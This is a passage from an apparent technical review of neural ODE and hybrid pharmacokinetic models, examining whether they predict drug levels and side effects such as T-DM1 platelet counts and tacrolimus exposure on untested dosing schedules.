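In a further simulation, Bräm and colleagues trained on infusions that lasted 6 time units, at rates of 1 and 10. The model correctly predicted an infusion of 4 units at a rate of 7 and one of 8 units at a rate of 5. Both new infusions kept the concentration and the total dose within the training range, which the researchers give as a condition for such predictions. They also simulated a drug that binds to a scarce target. After training on doses of 50 and 200, the model predicted a dose of 100 well, but it missed the sudden drop just after the injection, when the drug binds to its target. No training samples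 were early enough to record that drop.

All of these tests used a single dose or a single infusion. Repeated doses are a problem for f₂ because it counts time from one injection. After a second injection, the tissues contain drug from both, but f₂ accounts only for the second dose if the clock restarts and only for the first if it doesn't. For a drug that obeys superposition, the modeller could add one copy of f₂ for each dose, but this would supply by hand a rule that the network was supposed to make unnecessary. Bräm and colleagues left repeated dosing to later work.

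### Repeated doses and changed intervals

Two years later, Ruppert and van Noort, in *Performance of Neural Ordinary Differential Equations in a multiple dose pharmacometrics setting*, used a network that does not take time as an input. It receives the amounts of drug in the depot (where the drug is held before absorption), the blood and the tissues, and returns four flows. They trained it on six doses over 48 hours and tested it on the next 144 hours, when the simulated patient took 19 more doses.

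They also tried to push the network towards sensible behaviour with penalties, which are extra terms in the training error that grow when, for example, the model predicts a negative amount. Penalising large network weights, which discourages abrupt changes in the learned function, reduced the error in the test period by 91% when training samples were few and by 45% when they were plentiful. The penalties with a pharmacological meaning were less dependable. Penalising negative flows halved the test error at best and increased it by 20% at worst. Penalising negative amounts reduced the error on every dataset except the one with the most samples, where it rose by 30% to 50%.

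Ruppert and van Noort also imposed mass balance, the rule that drug leaving one compartment must enter another or leave the body. This made training converge more easily when they combined it with other penalties. A penalty acts only on the states that occur during training, so it does not guarantee mass balance on a new schedule. The modeller can make mass balance hold exactly on any schedule by subtracting each flow from one compartment and adding it to the next.

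The setting was easier than a clinical one because the network had noiseless measurements from all three compartments, whereas a clinic can usually measure only the blood. The test may also have continued the old schedule rather than tried a new one, since six doses in 48 hours and 19 in the next 144 are consistent with one dose every eight hours throughout.

Olsson and Torstensson did change the schedule. In their simulation, a tablet passes through the gut into a single compartment, and clearance depends on weight and age. One group of 100 patients took no drug, another took 100 mg daily for five days, and a third took 50 mg daily for ten days. The neural ODE received the current concentration, the dose, the time since the last dose and the patient's characteristics. It remained accurate at more than twice the largest training dose, where a recurrent network and a simple feed-forward network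 did much worse.

This is consistent with Bräm and colleagues' failure at a dose of 20, because Olsson and Torstensson's training data contained three dose levels, including zero, and their drug was linear. A network that had learned the straight line through those levels only had to continue it. If elimination had been saturable, continuing that line would have given wrong predictions. Olsson and Torstensson acknowledge that data from a differential equation may favour a model that solves one. They argue that sparse sampling, with 35 points per patient, reduces this advantage, but the sampled data still come from a differential equation.

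Training the neural ODE took about five hours, so Olsson and Torstensson also developed a faster method, flow matching, which trains the network directly on slopes estimated from neighbouring measurements. This took 18 minutes. An early version predicted new dose sizes about as well as the original model, but it failed when simulated patients took doses every 12 or 48 hours instead of every 24. It had learned to associate each dose with a particular peak concentration, so it could not represent the drug building up over repeated doses.

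For example, the imaginary drug reaches a steady-state peak of 2.67 mg/L with 100 mg every 24 hours and 4 mg/L with 100 mg every 12 hours. A model that learns that 100 mg brings the level to 2.67 mg/L fits the steady-state peaks on the daily schedule perfectly but underestimates the twice-daily peak by a third. Testing it on other dose sizes at 24-hour intervals would not reveal the error.

Olsson and Torstensson first removed the current concentration from the inputs for the rising part of the curve, but the model then greatly overestimated the levels after larger doses. Making the rise depend on the time since the last dose worked better, though predictions for shorter intervals were still imperfect.

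The thesis also covers nausea, a side effect for which the researchers had no differential equation. A statistical model generated the share of patients with nausea in each of 36 weeks as the dose rose in steps. The researchers trained a neural ODE on three plans for raising the dose, all with weekly or fortnightly steps, and tested it on eight others. It predicted four of these reasonably well but did poorly on the four with monthly steps. Including a monthly plan in training improved those predictions, and the largest error was then for a plan that ended at 800 mg, a dose absent from the training data. However, the researchers chose this training set by comparing errors on the test plans, so the improvement is probably somewhat overstated.

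### Learning only the absorption

A more cautious approach is to keep the equations that pharmacologists trust and learn the one process they are unsure of. In 2023, Valderrama, Ponce-Bobadilla and colleagues, in *Benefits of integrating machine learning with clinical pharmacology principles for predictive pharmacokinetic modeling*, did this for a drug injected under the skin. Write A for the amount still under the skin, x for the amount in the body, and τ for the time since the last injection. Their model then has the form

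dA/dt = −f(A, τ)

dx/dt = f(A, τ) − (CL/V)x.

Each injection adds its dose to A. A neural network, f, gives the rate of absorption, and training fits f while also estimating the clearance and the volume. The network's last layer keeps its output positive, so drug cannot flow back under the skin. But the output never reaches exactly zero, so the model could predict a little absorption from an empty depot unless the modeller adds a separate constraint.

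Valderrama and colleagues simulated 800 patients who injected the drug weekly for 70 days, in eight groups with doses from 80 to 220 mg. They compared the hybrid with a neural ODE and another neural network, neither of which had a fixed equation for elimination. When trained on frequent samples from 680 patients, all three models predicted those patients' later concentrations well, with average errors of 3% to 8%.

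When the simulated patients stopped taking the drug, the hybrid's average error was 16%, compared with 114% to 175% for the other models. In the training data, another injection always followed within a week, so no measurements showed a longer decline. The hybrid could still predict one because its elimination equation makes the drug level halve at a constant interval once absorption ends.

The researchers also tested a missed dose and doses of 150 and 230 mg. In the most realistic version, with 48 training patients, fewer samples and larger errors at higher concentrations, the hybrid's average error was between 9% and 14% in every test. The other models' errors ranged from 15% to 367%. The hybrid did well, but the new doses were not very demanding, because 150 mg lies between two training doses and 230 mg is only 5% above the highest. The missed dose and the end of treatment both lengthened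 the gap between injections, and no test shortened it.

A shorter interval would be harder for the absorption network. Suppose a patient injects 100 mg every three days, and 40 mg of the previous dose is still under the skin at the next injection. The network receives A = 140 mg and τ = 0, as it would after a fresh injection of 140 mg. Valderrama and colleagues generated their data with a Weibull formula, in which absorption can speed up or slow down over time. If a real drug behaves like this, the old 40 mg should be absorbed at a different rate from the new 100 mg, but the inputs don't include its age. On a weekly schedule, this hardly matters if little drug is left by the next injection.

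One solution is to give every dose its own clock. Krishnan, Wilbaux and colleagues, in *A Neural ODE-Based Framework for Modeling Delayed and Multi-Phase Drug Absorption* (2025), use a network to learn a single delay curve, h, which describes how quickly a dose reaches the blood. The total rate of absorption is then the sum of the doses' separate contributions:

D₁ h(t − t₁) + D₂ h(t − t₂) + …

They tested it on a simulated capsule that releases its drug in three bursts. A conventional model of delayed absorption underestimated the peak concentration by 12.4% on average, and the model with the learned delay overestimated it by 2.2%. The learned delay also fitted the data better than a less constrained absorption network similar to Valderrama and colleagues'. But all 100 simulated patients took one dose a day, so the comparison did not test whether separate clocks help when the dosing interval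 changes.

Wehenkel, Behrmann and colleagues (2022) showed in *Robust Hybrid Learning With Expert Augmentation* that hybrid models can also fail outside their training range when the fixed equation is correct. Many hybrids, like the one for fluorouracil, use an encoder to estimate the equation's parameters. In one of the paper's examples, the fixed equation describes a pendulum without friction, a learned term adds the friction, and the encoder estimates the pendulum's natural frequency from a recording of its swings. Although the equation holds at any frequency, the encoder has learned only from the frequencies in the training data, and predictions become very poor for pendulums outside that range.

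Their remedy, expert augmentation, uses the trained model to generate more examples. An expert chooses a wider range of realistic frequencies, and the model simulates pendulums across that range. The encoder then trains again on the old and new examples, while the learned friction term stays unchanged. This improved predictions outside the original range for three simulated systems and a real double pendulum.

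In pharmacology, the same method might help an encoder estimate clearance in patients who eliminate a drug unusually slowly. It offers less help with a new schedule, because it assumes that the learned part of the equation is already exact throughout the wider range, an assumption Wehenkel and colleagues call strong. In Valderrama and colleagues' model, the learned part is absorption, and its accuracy at shorter intervals is in doubt. Any error in it would carry over to the simulated patients on a three-day schedule, and an encoder trained on them would adapt to the error.

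### Fixing superposition and learning the curve

Issa, Sahota and colleagues, in *ConstrainNODE-PK* (2026), go further and build superposition into the model for the whole path of an injected drug. Each patient has a single-dose curve g, and the model predicts any schedule by adding up copies of g, one for each dose. The program learns g within strict limits:

g(t) = (1/V) × (w₁e^(−λ₁t) + w₂e^(−λ₂t) + …) × e^(−s(t)).

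The volume V and the rates λ are positive, and the weights w are at least zero and add up to 1. The sum of exponentials can reproduce a drug with one, two or three compartments, because unneeded terms can shrink to zero. The last factor contains the neural network, whose output s(t) never decreases over time, so the factor can make the curve fall faster but cannot make it rise.

Because g is positive and always falls, any sum of its copies is positive and falls between injections. This is true for every schedule, including those absent from training. Penalties like Ruppert and van Noort's encourage these properties but do not guarantee them.

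Issa and colleagues trained the model on simulated patients who received a two-compartment drug once a day, then predicted drug levels for patients who received the same daily amount in three doses. They judged the predictions by coverage, the share of actual measurements that fall inside the model's 95% prediction interval. To calculate this interval for each planned measurement, the model simulates many patients, with random differences between them and random measurement error, and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. Coverage should be close to 95%. Lower coverage means that the predictions are off-centre or the intervals are too narrow. Very wide intervals can reach high coverage without being useful, so the predicted spread also needs to be checked.

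| Model, trained on once-daily dosing | Coverage on three-times-daily dosing |
|---|---|
| ConstrainNODE-PK | 95.6% |
| Population model with the true equations | 94.9% |
| Unconstrained neural ODE | 49.8% |

ConstrainNODE-PK's prediction errors also had about the right spread. On a scale where a correct model's errors have a standard deviation of 1, its errors had a standard deviation of 0.975. The researchers gave the population model the equations that had generated the data, an advantage it would not have with a real drug. The best argument for ConstrainNODE-PK is that it matched the population model without anyone choosing the number of compartments.

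The unconstrained neural ODE had fitted the once-daily data acceptably, yet about half of the new measurements fell outside its intervals. It probably failed because it had learned the timing of the doses along with the behaviour of the drug. Concentrations outside the training range cannot explain the failure. For a drug that obeys superposition, each level on the three-times-daily schedule is the average of three once-daily levels taken eight hours apart, so it must lie within their range. Checking the concentration range on Bräm and colleagues' plot would therefore not have revealed the problem.

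Issa and colleagues also report small errors for individual patients on the new schedule, with a median error of 1.95% in exposure. These errors are weaker evidence than the coverage figures, because an encoder had already received the patient's levels on that schedule, an advantage the hybrid model for fluorouracil also had. The predictions behind the coverage figures used no measurements from the new patients.

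Olsson and Torstensson's work shows how hard it is to get reliable ranges from a neural ODE without the right structure. They estimated the uncertainty in the average patient's concentration both by training several copies of the model on resampled data and by randomly switching off parts of the network. They tested both methods on 21 simulated datasets, predicting the levels after five doses of 25 mg and five of 150 mg. The true average should have fallen within one standard deviation of the prediction about 68% of the time, and within two about 95% of the time. With both methods, it fell within these ranges too rarely at the peaks and troughs. The researchers note that poor predictions of the average may have contributed as much as poor estimates of the uncertainty.

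The success of ConstrainNODE-PK is limited by the choice of test drugs, because all six that Issa and colleagues simulated obeyed superposition, the rule that the model assumes. The researchers also applied the model to real measurements of indomethacin, a painkiller, and diazepam, a sedative, but they tested the change of schedule only in simulation.

Saturable elimination would break the rule, though a test like theirs might not show it. Take a drug with the average phenytoin values from the opening section, and suppose that it has a volume of 50 litres and that a nurse injects it. On 300 mg once a day, the steady-state level swings between 3.5 and 9.5 mg/L. A superposition model that fits this curve exactly would make the following predictions:

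| Schedule | Average predicted by superposition (mg/L) | True average (mg/L) |
|---|---|---|
| 300 mg once a day (training) | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| 100 mg three times a day | 6.3 | 6.0 |
| 133 mg three times a day | 8.4 | 16.0 |

The model's prediction is off by only about 4% when the same daily amount is split into three doses, an error that would be easy to miss among noisy measurements. Raising the daily amount by a third makes the prediction wrong by almost a factor of two. An accurate prediction for the split doses would therefore be little reason to trust the model with a higher dose.

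ConstrainNODE-PK might help because it lets the typical patient's parameters shift with the total daily dose. If the training data included several daily doses, the model could learn part of the fall in clearance, but data from a single daily dose provide no information about that shift. In Issa and colleagues' test, the daily dose stayed the same, so this part of the model never had to extrapolate.

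Bräm and colleagues' simulation of the drug with a scarce target suggests that an unconstrained network can learn the bend in the elimination curve, but it can do so only where the training data reach the bend. The once-daily data for the phenytoin-like drug stop at 9.5 mg/L, while on 133 mg three times a day its level would range from 14.7 to 17.4 mg/L.

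## Trastuzumab emtansine: from a dose every three weeks to weekly and three-day schedules

A method that can predict how simulated drugs behave on new schedules may still fail with a real drug. To test this, researchers need two groups of patients who took the same drug on different schedules, so they can train a model on one group and test it on the other. They can do this for levels of the cancer drug trastuzumab emtansine, or T-DM1. Researchers also used a learned model to simulate T-DM1's main side effect on a schedule that no patient in their data had received.

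T-DM1 is an antibody-drug conjugate, an antibody with a cell poison attached. The antibody, trastuzumab, binds to HER2, a protein that some breast cancers produce in large amounts, and the cancer cells take in both the antibody and the poison. Doctors give 3.6 mg per kilogram of body weight into a vein every three weeks to patients whose HER2-positive cancer has spread despite treatment with trastuzumab and a taxane, a type of chemotherapy. The dose cannot go much higher because T-DM1 lowers the number of platelets, the cell fragments that help blood to clot. When the count falls too far, doctors delay or reduce the next dose.

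*Deep learning prediction of patient response time course from early data* (Lu, Bender and colleagues, 2020) used records of 665 patients from five trials. Of these, 644 received the drug every three weeks, 636 of them at the standard dose of 3.6 mg/kg. The other 21 came from an early trial that compared doses, and received 1.2 to 2.9 mg/kg every week, 13 of them at 2.4 mg/kg.

### What each schedule leaves out

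The table gives a rough estimate of how the dosing interval affects the amount of T-DM1 in the body at steady state, per kilogram of body weight, on the two main schedules and the simulated one. The calculation assumes a one-compartment model and a half-life of four days, which is close to the drug's real half-life.

| Schedule | Average dose per week (mg/kg) | Highest amount (mg/kg) | Lowest amount (mg/kg) |
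|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 mg/kg every three weeks | 1.2 | 3.7 | 0.1 |
| 2.4 mg/kg every week | 2.4 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| 1.0 mg/kg every three days | 2.3 | 2.5 | 1.5 |

On the three-week cycle, less than 3% of a dose is left at the next dose, so a model that treated every dose as the patient's first would fit the data from that cycle almost perfectly. On the weekly schedule, where 30% of each dose remains after a week, the same model would underestimate every steady-state level by 30%, and on the three-day schedule by 59%.

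While weekly treatment continues, a patient's drug level never falls for more than a week before the next dose. To predict the three-week cycle, a model trained on weekly patients has to extend the decline by another two weeks, down to about a tenth of the lowest level in its training data. Predicting in the opposite direction poses a different problem, so a model could pass one test and fail the other.

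### The test across schedules

In *Neural-ODE for pharmacokinetics modeling and its advantage to alternative machine learning models*, Lu, Deng and colleagues (2021) compared a neural ODE with a population model, LightGBM, and a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a type of recurrent network, on T-DM1 levels from two treatment schedules. They found that the models performed similarly when the training and test patients had the same schedule, but the neural ODE did substantially better on a new schedule.

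Much of this difference probably comes from how the models handle earlier doses. In the neural ODE, as Janssen and colleagues describe it, one network turns the patient's data into a short list of numbers, the latent state. A solver carries this state forward in time, accounting for each dose as it occurs, and another network converts the state into a concentration. The state therefore already reflects what remains of last week's dose when the next one is given. During the three-week cycle, the amount of drug also passes through the whole range reached on the weekly schedule, from 1.0 to 3.4 mg/kg, so a network that had learned how the drug declines at those amounts could apply this to weekly dosing.

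An LSTM has no built-in rule that doses add up, so it has to learn from examples how much an earlier dose contributes. In three-weekly records, that contribution is almost nothing. LightGBM has the same difficulty unless its inputs describe the earlier doses.

This explanation does not cover the population model, because its compartments add up doses correctly on any schedule if the drug obeys superposition. Any advantage over that model would have to have another cause, perhaps better estimates of how individual patients handle the drug.

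Xu and colleagues report that the test ran in both directions, from three-weekly to weekly dosing and the reverse, and that the neural ODE was the best model across schedules. Their review gives neither the number of patients nor the size of the improvement. A clinic would need to know the size of the remaining error, because the best of four models could still be wrong by 5% or by 40%. The weekly group was probably small. If it came from the same early trial as the platelet study, it had only about 20 patients, so each direction of the test involved either training or testing on very few people.

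Janssen and colleagues report that the neural ODE also passed the zero-dose test that the warfarin network failed. According to the review *The Role of “Physiologically Based Pharmacokinetic Model (PBPK)” New Approach Methodology (NAM)*, only the neural ODE produced continuous curves with the right pattern in simulated experiments. The three-week cycle may have made the zero-dose test easier. Drug levels fall almost to zero before each new dose, so the training data include many measurements from patients with hardly any drug left. The warfarin network had to extrapolate to a dose far below any in its training data.

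A weakness of the design could still cause errors on frequent dosing. Maurel, Guilloux and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning pharmacokinetic dynamics with structured neural ODEs for precision dosing* that each dose changes a latent state that also describes the patient. Suppose one number in that state indicates that a woman clears the drug slowly, and each dose shifts this number slightly. On the standard schedule, the shift occurs once every three weeks, and training can compensate for it. On the three-day schedule, it occurs seven times in the same period, so the state may gradually come to describe a different patient. In a compartment model, a dose changes the amount of drug but not the clearance.

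### Two places for the dose

The platelet study, later published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, separates the patient from the schedule more clearly. Its model takes in doses in two places. The first is the patient's record, a table of times, measured drug levels, platelet counts and the doses actually given. The second is a separate set of doses for the model to base its prediction on. To simulate a new schedule, the researcher changes only the second set.

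A recurrent network condenses the record into four numbers, p, that describe how the patient handles the drug. Another condenses it into ten numbers, q, that describe how the patient's platelets respond. With u for the amounts of drug in the body, C for the concentration in the blood and z for four quantities that represent the state of the platelets, the rest of the model has the form

du/dt = f(u, p), with the dose added to u each time the patient receives one

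dz/dt = h(z, C, q).

The functions f and h are neural networks. The program starts with no drug in the body, moves forward a quarter of a day at a time, and replaces any negative amount of drug with zero.

The equations form a one-way chain from dose to concentration to effect, so the concentration affects the platelet count but is not affected by it. Doses at the second entry point can change the platelet count only by changing the concentration, which prevents the model from learning some false patterns. A network with dosing dates as a direct input to the platelet equation might learn that counts drop some days after every clinic visit, and then predict a drop after a visit at which the patient received nothing. With the chain, a missed dose can change the predicted count only by lowering the concentration.

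Even with this chain, the model can still learn the wrong effect of a dose. During training, the doses at the two entry points are always identical, so the model never has to fit a case in which the record comes from one schedule and the outcome from another. Because the measured levels in the record already indicate how much drug was in the patient's blood, the network can fit the later levels partly from the record and give too little weight to the doses at the second entry point. Maurel and colleagues found this when they retrained the drug-level part of the design on simulated tacrolimus patients. Neither the training error nor a test on other patients whose two sets of doses also match would reveal the problem.

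### Forecasting platelets on the usual schedule

Lu and colleagues trained the model on 532 of the 665 patients and tested it on the remaining 133. They included each training patient five times, once with the complete record and four times with the measurements cut off after 21, 35, 42 or 63 days, so that the network would learn to forecast from early data. They trained the drug part first, froze it, and then trained the platelet part on the measured counts.

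The comparison model was a population model that extends a standard description of how chemotherapy affects blood cells. In that description, the drug acts on dividing cells in the bone marrow, whose descendants reach the blood after a delay, and a low count speeds up production. The population model described the platelets with six quantities and had ten parameters that varied between patients. Both models used the test patients' early measurements to predict all their later counts. R² is the share of the variation in those counts that a model explains.

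| Measurements used | Counts predicted | R², population model | R², neural model |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 21 days | From day 21 | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| First 42 days | From day 42 | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| First 63 days | From day 63 | 0.46 | 0.55 |

With only the first 21 days of measurements, the neural model predicted platelet counts from day 42 onward better (R² of 0.45) than the population model did with 42 days. For patients on the usual schedule, this is fairly good evidence that the network learned something about platelets that the population model did not capture.

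The errors were still large. In the first row of the table, the neural model's typical error (root mean square) was about 56 billion platelets per litre, compared with 62 billion for the population model. Predicting the average count for everybody would have given an error of about 80 billion. Doctors generally regard a count below 50 billion as a severe fall, so a prediction that is off by 56 billion could fail to show one.

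Both models also received the test patients' actual later doses, which a doctor on day 21 would not know. Because doctors delay or reduce T-DM1 when platelets fall, the later doses partly depended on the counts that the models had to predict. The table therefore shows how well the models predict platelets once the doses are known. A doctor forecasting a patient's whole course of treatment would also have to predict those delays and reductions.

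These results provide little evidence about accuracy on a new schedule. Only 21 of the 665 patients had weekly doses, so a test group of 133 would include about four of them if the split was random, and Lu and colleagues did not report accuracy for these patients separately. The R² of 0.51 almost entirely reflects accuracy for dosing every three weeks.

### One milligram every three days

Lu and colleagues then simulated three schedules for the 532 training patients: 3.6 mg/kg every three weeks, 2.4 mg/kg every week and 1.0 mg/kg every three days. No patient had received the drug every three days. The researchers chose 1.0 mg/kg because it gives nearly the same weekly amount as 2.4 mg/kg once a week. They kept each patient's real record at the first entry point, entered the new schedule at the second, and plotted the median and the 5th-to-95th percentile range.

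In the simulation of the three-day schedule, the drug built up over successive doses and the platelet count fluctuated frequently. The researchers considered both patterns realistic and described the results as "meaningful extrapolations". In a conference abstract, Lu (2021) also listed generalisation across dosing regimens among the method's strengths. But there were no measured drug levels or platelet counts on this schedule to compare with the predictions.

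Accumulation is worth checking for because some networks get it wrong; Olsson and Torstensson's early flow-matching model, for instance, could not represent it. But a model can show accumulation and still predict drug amounts that are far off. On the three-day schedule, the amount of drug in the body would peak at about 2.5 mg/kg with a half-life of four days, 2.0 mg/kg with three days, and 2.9 mg/kg with five. All three curves climb over the first few doses and then level off, so a check for that shape alone would accept any of them.

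The way Lu and colleagues trained the model also made it almost certain to show accumulation. They fitted the drug part of the network to the predictions of an existing two-compartment population model of T-DM1, not directly to the patients' blood levels. On the test patients, the network's predictions agreed closely with that model from day 21 onwards, with an R² of 0.98. This figure measures how well the network copied the population model, including any errors in it. The accumulation on the three-day schedule therefore comes mainly from equations that pharmacologists had written earlier, and is poor evidence for the paper's broader claim that a network can learn such equations directly from patient data.

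For someone who only wants to know the drug levels, the imitation is reassuring, because there is reason to expect a compartment model to stay accurate on a new schedule, and a network that copies it well may stay accurate too. But the network copied the model's output only on schedules that patients had received. Lu and colleagues could have run the original population model on the three-day schedule and compared the curves point by point, without any new patients. They report only that the accumulation matched what they expected of T-DM1. If the original model already gives the right levels, the network adds nothing to this part of the prediction.

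Even a perfect copy would share the original model's assumptions. The original's two compartments and four parameters imply a constant clearance. If HER2 in the body binds and removes a noticeable share of a small dose, the first doses of 1.0 mg/kg would disappear faster than the model predicts. This would be hard to detect in the data, since only four of the 665 patients received doses below 1.2 mg/kg.

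The patients dosed weekly make the weekly simulation a weaker test of the model and the three-day simulation somewhat more credible. About 17 of these 21 patients would be in the training set if the split was random, so the simulation of 2.4 mg/kg every week was not a prediction for an untried schedule, although there were few data on it. The simulated platelet counts varied less than on the three-week cycle but fell to a similar low point, as they did in simulations from the population model. This agreement is weak support, because T-DM1 trial data had informed both models. For the three-day schedule, the weekly patients provide the only substantial information about platelets at twice the usual amount of drug per week. Without them, the model would have had to extrapolate to that exposure as well as to a new interval.

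An important difference remains between the three-day schedule and those in the data, where every patient's bone marrow had regular periods with less drug. On the rough calculation above, the amount of drug on the three-day schedule never falls below 1.5 mg/kg after reaching steady state. On 3.6 mg/kg every three weeks, it is above 1.5 mg/kg for only about the first five of every 21 days. Even patients on the highest doses, 2.9 mg/kg every week or 4.8 mg/kg every three weeks, would have spent no more than about a week at a time above that amount.

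The three-day schedule holds the drug concentration near one level for longer than the existing data cover. Checking the range of concentrations would not reveal this gap, because every level on the three-day schedule also occurs on the three-week cycle. Platelets could keep falling on the three-day schedule if the marrow needs periods of low concentration to recover. But if the damage comes mainly from high peaks, the steadier concentration could harm platelets less than the weekly schedule does. A network that fits the existing data well could predict either outcome.

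The frequent fluctuations in the simulated platelet counts do not help decide between these possibilities. Platelets survive in the blood for more than a week, so a three-day cycle in drug levels should cause only small fluctuations in the count. A doctor needs to know how low the count settles after several months, and two models with the same fluctuations could predict very different levels.

Dose reductions also make prediction harder. The simulation keeps every patient on the full dose, but in the trials doctors reduced or delayed doses for patients whose platelet counts fell too far. The patients with long records at full dose were therefore mostly those who tolerated the drug. For the sensitive patients, the model has to predict months of uninterrupted full-dose treatment from records in which doses were reduced or delayed.

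Lu and colleagues could have tested part of the platelet prediction with the data they had, by training the model without any of the 21 patients dosed weekly and then predicting those patients' platelet counts. This would have shown whether the model can extend from three-weekly to weekly dosing. The 2021 study did the same kind of test for drug levels. A bad result would have been reason enough to reject the simulation, although a good one would still have left the three-day schedule, with its constant exposure, untested.

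### Later models of conjugates and side effects

The T-DM1 models follow a single concentration, although a conjugate can break down in the body. In *High-dimensional neural ODE model to characterize clinical pharmacokinetics*, Huang, Bräm and colleagues (2026) model four quantities for conjugates that carry a different poison, MMAE. These are total antibody, intact conjugate, MMAE still attached to antibodies, and free MMAE. The researchers compare using a separate neural ODE for each quantity with using one for all four.

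Whether one network predicts both the conjugate and free MMAE, or each has its own network, could matter for a new schedule. Free MMAE comes from the conjugate, so its level depends on how much conjugate is present and how quickly the conjugate breaks down. A single network can represent this link, but a separate network for free MMAE has to learn its rise and fall without the conjugate's level, and the pattern it learns on one schedule may not hold when doses are closer together. If free MMAE causes a side effect, an accurate prediction for the intact conjugate would not be enough to predict it.

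*Assessment of neural ODEs for modeling of longitudinal adverse events data*, a conference abstract on predicting new treatment regimens, concludes that neural ODEs may be valuable for forecasting side effects over time because their predictions appear to agree with the test data. Such agreement is stronger evidence when the test schedules differ more from those in training. Olsson and Torstensson's nausea model did poorly on plans that raised the dose monthly until they added a monthly plan to the training data. Lu and colleagues could not have corrected their platelet model this way because they had no data from patients on the three-day schedule.

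## Tacrolimus: accurate at the current dose, wrong at the next one

Doctors use tacrolimus to keep the immune system from rejecting a transplanted kidney, and they often change the dose in the weeks after surgery. Each time, they have to predict the patient's drug levels at a new dose, usually without any measurements from that patient at that dose. A model fitted to other patients can help only if it has learned how changing the dose affects drug levels within the same person.

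Too little tacrolimus can lead to rejection, and too much can damage the kidneys and nervous system, so clinics measure its level in the blood and adjust the dose. They usually take one sample just before the morning dose, when the level is lowest. To set a target for this trough, they draw on expert guidance such as the consensus report *Therapeutic Drug Monitoring of Tacrolimus-Personalized Therapy* (2019). The target is typically 7 to 9 ng/mL in the first three months after transplant.

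The trough is a stand-in for exposure (AUC), which is more closely related to benefit and harm. Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Discordance between trough concentration and tacrolimus exposure*, measured both in 80 kidney recipients in Seoul. The median trough fell from 7.2 ng/mL on the day of surgery to 6.4 a week later, but the median exposure over 12 hours fell much more, from 139 to 105 ng·h/mL. Even a week after surgery, the trough accounted for only 43% of the variation in exposure.

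The doses in the same study show how monitoring makes the dose depend on the patient. The median trough jumped to 12.7 ng/mL on the day after surgery, and doctors cut the median daily dose from 5.5 to 4.0 mg. When the trough then fell too low, they raised the dose, which reached 7.5 mg by the eighth day, but the trough that day was still lower than it had been on 5.5 mg. Anyone who compared only these two days might conclude that higher doses lower tacrolimus levels.

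Measuring exposure directly takes 8 to 12 blood samples, as Maurel, Guilloux and colleagues explain in *Latent Neural Ordinary Differential Equations for Model-Informed Precision Dosing* (2026). A clinic can instead take two or three samples, typically just before a dose and one and three hours after it, and use Bayesian estimation to fill in the rest of the drug's concentration curve. *Calcineurin inhibitor monitoring in allogeneic hematopoietic cell transplantation* says this approach is increasingly used in kidney transplantation.

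### The exposure a patient already has

Maurel and colleagues wanted to estimate the curve without fixed equations. Their neural ODE, like the one for T-DM1 levels, represents the patient by a latent state. In their model, this state is ten numbers that an encoder calculates from the three samples, the dose and facts such as the patient's genotype.

*Latent Neural-ODE for Model-Informed Precision Dosing*, a conference abstract, compared this model with Bayesian estimation on simulated patients. When the population model had the right equations, the two methods were about equally accurate, with typical errors (root mean square) of 16.7% for the neural ODE and 16.6% for Bayesian estimation. When the patients had saturable elimination but the population model assumed a constant clearance, the errors were 15.4% for the neural ODE and 23.6% for Bayesian estimation. The researchers concluded that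 the neural ODE was more robust to wrong equations.

The November 2026 version of *Learning pharmacokinetic dynamics with structured neural ODEs for precision dosing* discloses that the researchers used the network from the point in training where its error on the test patients was lowest. This biased the comparison in favour of the neural ODE.

The neural ODE also did well on real patients. In the first test, its error was 8.0%, compared with 9.2% for the Bayesian software that a clinical service uses. That test was easy because the researchers had split the data by visit, so almost every test visit came from a patient whose other visits were in the training data. On a separate group of 72 recipients, the neural ODE's error was 10.5% and the clinical software's was 11.6%. Four of the neural ODE's predictions were off by more than 20%, compared with seven of the software's, a difference that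 could easily be due to chance.

All of these tests concerned the dose the patient was already taking. A doctor who learns the exposure is too low has to choose a higher dose, and none of the figures above measure how well the model would predict exposure at that dose.

### The same patient at another dose

No real patient takes two doses at once, so Maurel and colleagues tested this with simulated patients. Each patient had two visits, with the same physiology at both but a separate random dose between 1 and 8 mg at each. Elimination was saturable. A model received three samples from the first visit and had to predict exposure at both visits. The researchers trained on 100 patients and tested on 1,100, keeping only those whose average drug level at the first visit was plausible for a patient in treatment.

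They gave this task to the two-entry model that Lu and colleagues had used for T-DM1, which takes the patient's record through one entry point and the doses to simulate through the other. When trained on single visits, the model had a median error of 11.9% at the current dose and 60.4% at the alternative dose.

A short formula shows how both figures can come from the same model. Let L be the exposure that the three samples imply, d the dose in the record, and d′ the dose at the second entry point. Suppose the model predicts

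exposure = L × (d′/d)^e.

During training on single visits, d′ always equals d, so the fraction is 1 and the prediction is L for any exponent e. Every value of e therefore fits the training data equally well. With e = 0, changing the dose doesn't change the predicted exposure. With e = 1, doubling the dose doubles it, as it should for a drug with constant clearance. With saturable elimination, e should be above 1.

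Maurel and colleagues measured this exponent, which they call the dose elasticity, between 1 and 8 mg. It was 1.43 for the simulated patients and 0.34 for the two-entry model, so doubling the dose multiplies the true exposure by about 2.7 but the predicted exposure by about 1.3. A model of the researchers' own, trained on single visits, had the same problem, with an error of about 10% at the current dose and 83% at the alternative dose.

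This result does not prove that Lu and colleagues' T-DM1 model had the same fault. They had cut many of the training records short and trained the network to predict later levels, so the later doses provided some information that the shortened records did not. Maurel and colleagues also wrote their own implementation and did not tune it. But the retest does show that giving the dose a separate entry point does not guarantee that a model will use it.

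The remedy was to train on pairs of visits. The program encodes the patient from the first visit, enters the dose from the second, and compares its prediction with the levels measured at that visit. It then swaps the two visits and repeats the process. Because d′ now differs from d, a model with the wrong exponent has a large training error. The two-entry model's elasticity rose to 1.20 and 1.36 in two training runs, and its error at the alternative dose fell to 15.9%. A third run failed near the end of training and predicted about half the correct exposure for every patient. Maurel and colleagues found that training on patients seen at two doses improved accuracy more than any change to the network's design.

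### Moving the patient's state

Maurel and colleagues then built the effect of a dose change into the network. In their dose-shift model, the encoder again produces a latent state of ten numbers, z₁ to z₁₀, from the samples at the current dose. To predict the levels at another dose, the model changes each number:

zᵢ′ = γᵢ zᵢ + βᵢ.

Two small networks calculate the multipliers γ and the additions β from the old and new doses alone, so every patient with the same dose change gets the same γ and β. The effect still differs between patients because they start from different values of z. The neural ODE then starts from the updated z, and its equation does not include the dose.

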